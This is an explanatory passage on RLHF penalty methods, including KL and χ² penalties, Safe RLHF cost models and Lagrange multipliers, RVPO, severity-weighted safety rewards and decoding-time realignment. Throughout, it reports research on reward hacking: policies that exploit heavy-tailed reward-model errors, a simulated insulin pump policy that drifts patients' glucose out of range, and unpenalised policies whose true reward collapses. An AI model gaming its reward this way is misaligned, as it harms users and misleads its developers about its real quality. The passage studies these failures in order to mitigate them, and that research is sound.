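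Suppose that errors under the reference model have a heavy tail, with a probability of 1/t² that an error exceeds t. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one answer in a million. If a policy raises that rate to one in a hundred and otherwise copies the reference, its average score rises by at least 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.08. If it instead makes errors above a million occur in one answer in 100,000, it still gains at least 10 points, and the divergence falls to 0.00015. Nearly all its answers are unchanged, so their true value hardly changes. With a light tail of exp(−t), the first change would have a divergence of 9.9.

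Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for every heavy-tailed error. But if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, they prove that the best policy's true value grows without bound as β shrinks. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent. The first theorem shows only that a bad policy can score well, and training may not find that policy.

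To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores for random text were harder to classify. When they searched for text with unusually high scores, they found a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points in average score, at a divergence of 13. Catastrophic failure therefore looks unlikely with these two models, but a later run may use a different source of reward. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward prevents the problem.

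A different weakness appears when a policy acts over many steps. The KL penalty in RLHF compares the choice of action in each state, and small changes in those choices can add up. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a simulated insulin pump. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They propose comparing occupancy measures instead, with the χ² divergence

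χ² = Σ d(s, a)²/d̄(s, a) − 1

where d̄ belongs to the reference policy. The objective is the average proxy reward (the imperfect reward used for training) minus a weight times the square root of χ². They also derive the weight:

σ × √(1 − correlation²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and the correlation is between the proxy and true rewards under that policy. With σ = 2, the weight is 1.2 for a correlation of 0.8 and 1.6 for a correlation of 0.6. If the penalised objective exceeds the reference policy's proxy reward, the true reward must have improved too.

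Unlike most penalty weights, this one has a formula, but its value doesn't carry over to a training run with a new reference policy, because both σ and the correlation change. Estimating the correlation requires some knowledge of the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

The table gives the median true reward over five seeds in three simulators, with the best weight for each penalty.

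| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The action penalty prevented disaster in every task, but it barely improved on the reference policy in the last two. The experimenters chose the best weights using the true reward, which a designer normally can't see.

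For a chatbot that writes one answer per prompt, penalising actions is the same as penalising occupancies, so the two penalties tested differed only in their divergence, χ² or KL. The test used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The median score was 16.94 with χ², 16.81 with KL, 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 without a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between actions and occupancies to matter more as language models use tools and hold longer conversations.

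Kwa and colleagues say the heavy-tail problem affects KL divergence over both actions and occupancies, so switching from one to the other would not solve it. χ² does better in the example above, where it is about 100 in both versions while KL shrinks nearly to zero. With an even heavier tail, such as 1/t^1.5, χ² would shrink too.

### Separate reward and cost models

A penalty on distance from a reference says nothing about which departures are harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a learned measure of harm:

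1. Crowdworkers label each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings.
3. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, giving unsafe answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores.
4. PPO trains the language model to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit.

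The safety labels matter because rankings determine only the differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost would not change the rankings, so without the labels, a limit on the average cost would have no fixed meaning. The labels set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Since that is hard to enforce, they limit the average cost instead. Nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average −3, so a model can meet a limit of −3 while one answer in ten is clearly harmful.

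The training is a version of the Lagrangian loop, with the update

new λ = λ × exp(αλ × (average cost − limit))

where α is a step size. If λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises to 1.08. This rule keeps λ positive, whereas the ordinary loop can reduce it to zero.

Dai and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave both safe and harmful answers. Their settings show how much one team changed between runs.

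| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Alpaca-7B | Model from round 1 | Model from round 2 |
| Reward and cost models | New | New | New |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The instructions for judging harm carried over, but the trained cost model did not, and the limit changed after the first round. β stayed at 0.1, but its effect changed with λ. The algorithm attaches half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, which it multiplies by λ, so the penalty's weight relative to the reward is β(1 + λ)/2. This weight is 0.1 when λ is 1 and 0.2 when λ is 3.

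According to the crowdworkers, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. On the Elo scale used in chess, human judges rated the final model 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training data. The gains therefore come from new data as well as from the algorithm.

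To test the effect of the adjustable multiplier separately, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights reduced either helpfulness or harmlessness. Even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave worse results than the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Separate reward and cost models soon became a common design. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier paper on the safety data, had already trained a model with a fixed pair. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that process images as well as text. Other successors change the constraint or how it is solved. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three: HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO solves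 the constrained problem by supervised learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

### Computing the multiplier before training

In the Lagrangian loop, testing a new value of λ means training the language model further. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid this by using the simple form of the best policy under a KL penalty. With a cost term, that policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp((reward − λ × cost)/β). They can therefore estimate the policy's average cost before any training by reweighting the reference model's answers.

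Suppose the reckless answer in the earlier example has a cost of 1 and the careful one a cost of 0, and the developers want an average cost of at most 0.2. At that limit, the odds of the reckless answer are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the reference model writes both answers equally often, the odds after training are exp((1 − λ)/β). With β = 1, the multiplier λ that gives odds of 0.25 is 1 + log 4 = 2.39. The table shows how this multiplier changes between runs.

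| Reckless answers from the reference | β | Limit | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 | 3.20 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.2 | 3.39 |

The KL penalty also fixes a problem with the ordinary Lagrangian method, in which different policies could tie for best. At λ = 2.39, the best policy is unique and writes the reckless answer exactly 20% of the time.

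For real prompts, the method has three steps:

1. Sample many answers from the reference model and score each one with the reward and cost models.
2. Find the λ of zero or more that minimises β × log(average of exp((reward − λ(cost − δ))/β)), where the average is over the answers to one prompt and the result is then averaged over prompts.
3. Train the language model once on reward − λ × cost, with the usual KL penalty.

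The second step is an easy convex problem with one unknown for each constraint. Developers can reuse the same scored answers if they change β or the limit δ. They need new answers if they change the reference model, and new scores if they change the cost model.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, using 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They chose eight safety targets, calculated a multiplier for each, and trained a model with each multiplier. The measured improvements in safety were close to the predicted ones. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable multiplier when the targets were reasonably strict. With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the multiplier tended to be too high, especially for strict targets, perhaps because a small sample contains too few of the safest answers.

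The same cost model made the predictions and measured the results, so this part of the test checks the calculation, not whether the cost model scores harm accurately. In a separate check, GPT-4 rated the method as safer than the alternatives, including Safe RLHF, at any given level of helpfulness. The experiments used only one safety constraint.

A second version of the method replaces the reward and cost models with two language models, one trained only for helpfulness and the other only for safety. It calculates each score from how much the corresponding training changed the probability of an answer. This version did slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of the two models.

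### Can a reward or cost model serve another policy?

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF, and these worked in new training runs with a different algorithm. However, both projects started from Alpaca-7B and used closely related data, so the cost model scored answers similar to those it was trained on.

Dai and colleagues trained a unified reward model and cost model on data from all three rounds to compare the policies by the same standard, but they did not test an old cost model on a later policy's answers. The unified cost model agreed with the crowdworkers' safety labels 86% of the time, compared with 96%, 85% and 86% for the cost models from the first, second and third rounds. These figures come from different test sets, so the drop after the first round may only mean that the later answers were harder to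 judge.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, offers more direct evidence by comparing two ways of using a reward model. In *best-of-N* selection, a frozen language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. PPO training uses the reward model's scores to update the language model. The test included six reward models that shared a lineage with the policy (all six were built on versions of Tulu 8B) and had been trained on similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on other tasks. Their benchmark scores were therefore a poor guide to how well they would train a policy.

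Reward models with a different lineage from the policy, or with unfamiliar training prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N selection but worse in PPO training. A likely reason is that best-of-N selection only chooses among answers the policy already produces, while PPO can move the policy towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Because this group mixes the two kinds of mismatch, the result does not show that lineage alone matters. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top reward models, a higher score on the first RewardBench was associated with worse results after RLHF.

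A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still be a poor match for a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the reward model's scores have low variance under the starting policy, meaning that the answers the policy usually writes get nearly equal scores. Suppose two reward models both rank poor, fair and good answers correctly, but the first scores poor and fair answers nearly the same, while the second scores fair and good answers nearly the same. A policy that writes half poor and half fair answers would learn slowly from the first model, and a policy that writes half fair and half good answers would learn slowly from the second.

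| Reward model | Scores for poor, fair, good | Variance, poor-and-fair policy | Variance, fair-and-good policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1, 1.01 | 0.25 | 0.000025 |
| Second | 0, 0.01, 1 | 0.000025 | 0.245 |

The first reward model quickly trains the weaker policy to stop writing poor answers but gives the stronger policy almost no signal, while the second does the reverse. Training may therefore stall when a developer reuses a reward model after the policy has improved, even though the reward model is as accurate as before. Penalising variance in returns would reduce the reward variance that the policy learns from, so it could also slow learning.

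The theorem concerns the speed of training on a reward, and the RewardBench 2 results measure general performance. Neither shows whether a cost model will detect harm in another policy's answers. A cost model can serve as a common standard for several policies only if people check it on each policy's answers.

### Penalising disagreement among reward signals

Some developers score answers against separate requirements and average the scores, so a high score on one requirement can make up for failure on another. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) penalises disagreement among the scores. This disagreement is the variance across reward signals for a single answer, whereas return variance is measured across episodes.

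For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers, and each signal scores all of them. The algorithm standardises each signal by subtracting its mean over the group and dividing by its standard deviation. It then combines an answer's standardised scores Z into

−(1/k) log(average over signals of exp(−kZ))

This is the entropic utility from earlier with β = −k, applied to signals instead of returns. For small k it is close to the mean of the scores minus k/2 times their variance, and for very large k it is close to the lowest score. If one answer has standardised scores of 2 and −2 and another has 0 and 0, both have a mean of 0, but with k = 1 the first gets −1.33 and the second gets 0.

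The exponential form is also monotonic, unlike a plain variance penalty. With a weight of 1, the mean minus the variance is −1 for scores of 3, 0 and 0 but 0 for scores of 0, 0 and 0, so it ranks the better set lower. The exponential form at k = 1 gives 0.38 and 0, which ranks them correctly.

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to answer medical questions, with 5 to 17 signals per prompt, and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions. Each cell gives the average score over five seeds, first at the best point in training and then at the end.

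| Model size | Average of the signals | One overall score from a judge | RVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178; 0.111 | 0.167; 0.072 | 0.180; 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 0.192; 0.022 | 0.196; 0.160 | 0.214; 0.152 |
| 14 billion | 0.207; 0.042 | 0.242; 0.143 | 0.254; 0.217 |

The clearest benefit is that quality fell less by the end of training. At the best point, the advantage over the next-best method is small compared with the variation between seeds. HealthBench measures the quality of medical answers, including their accuracy and completeness, so these results cover more than harmfulness.

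The experiment also tests whether the penalty weight k can be reused. Montero and colleagues chose a schedule on the 7-billion-parameter model that raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training, then used it unchanged at the other two sizes. Standardising helps because the right k no longer depends on the signal's units. The final score is still sensitive to the schedule. In single runs at 7 billion parameters, it was 0.204 with the chosen schedule and 0.000 when k started from 1. They chose a different schedule for science questions, so k carried over to other model sizes but not to another subject.

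Standardising weakens the penalty for unsafe answers as they become more common, because each answer's penalty depends on what else the policy wrote. Suppose one signal records whether an answer meets a safety requirement. If 12 answers in a group of 16 meet it, each failure gets a standardised score of −1.73. If only 4 meet it, each failure gets −0.58. If none does, every answer gets 0 and the requirement has no effect, even though the policy is at its most dangerous. Standardising also cancels any weight the designer applied to a yes-or-no signal beforehand, so safety counts no more than formatting unless the designer applies the weight afterwards.

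The method also cannot distinguish a weak policy from an unreliable judge. When the experimenters removed all information from one signal by randomly flipping half of its labels, RVPO gave that signal 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, and using only the lowest score gave it 2.10 times.

### Penalising harm by its severity

OpenAI uses another form of penalty in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Earlier safety training taught models to comply with or refuse a request depending on the user's apparent intent. This works badly for *dual-use* questions, where the same information could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. The newer reward is based on the model's answer instead. It penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for direct help or indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative.

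Grading unsafe answers by severity means the model gains by making even an unsafe answer less harmful. If every unsafe answer loses 10 points, a model that has already included one risky detail loses nothing more by adding full instructions. If the penalty is instead 10 times a severity between 0 and 1, an answer with a severity of 0.2 loses 2 points and one with a severity of 0.9 loses 9.

OpenAI reports that the method made answers to dual-use questions safer, reduced the severity of the remaining failures and made models more helpful. It found these results both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier model o3. The comparison of released models is weaker evidence because the two models differ in more than their safety training. This definition of harm should be easier to reuse than a KL penalty because it needs no reference model and depends on the content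 of an answer and a written policy. However, the system that grades severity still has to work on each new model's answers.

### Changing the penalty weight on a frozen model

Developers usually find a good β by training several models and comparing them. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) shows how to imitate other values of β with one trained model and its reference. Apart from rescaling, the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's is exp(score/β), so raising this ratio to a power s gives the effect of training with β/s:

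new probability ∝ reference probability × (trained probability/reference probability)^s

In the first example, the reference model wrote the reckless answer half the time, and the model trained with β = 1 wrote it 73% of the time. With s = 2, the formula gives 88%, the same as training with β = 0.5. With s = 0.5 it gives 62%, and with s = 0 it returns the reference model.

A language model cannot apply the formula to every possible answer, so in practice it approximates the formula by mixing the two models' scores for the next token at each step. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of mixture. For example, suppose the first token is equally likely to be A or B under the reference. Answers that start with A are equally likely to score 2 or 0, while answers that start with B score 1. Training with β = 1 raises the probability of A to 61%. Training with β = 0.5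 would raise it to 79%, because the model could then steer more reliably towards the answer that scores 2. Mixing token by token with s = 2 raises it to only 70%.

The method avoids repeated training, but each answer takes more memory and computation because the system has to store both models and run both for every token. It also cannot account for a new kind of harm, because the ratio contains only the reward used in training.

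Changing β in this way can make the model exceed a safety limit that it met after training, because the multiplier was correct only for the original β. Suppose the developers trained with the multiplier of 2.39, so that the model writes the reckless answer 20% of the time. With s = 2, the share falls to 6%. With s = 0.5, which moves the model back towards its reference, the share rises to 33%, well above the limit.

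*Controlled decoding* leaves the reference model unchanged and trains a separate scorer to predict the reward an unfinished answer will receive if the reference model completes it. The system then raises the probability of tokens that lead to higher predictions. With one scorer for reward and another for cost, a user can change the weight on cost for each request. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also keeps the model frozen and sets the trade-off between reward and cost at the time of use.

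These scorers have the same weakness as a safety critic, because their predictions depend on which policy generates the rest of the text. In the example with A and B, the reference model would earn an average of 1 after either token, so the scorer gives both the same score, although a model that could steer its later choices would do better with A. The system also has to score many candidate tokens at every step. A new definition of harm requires a new scorer, but the language model can stay unchanged.
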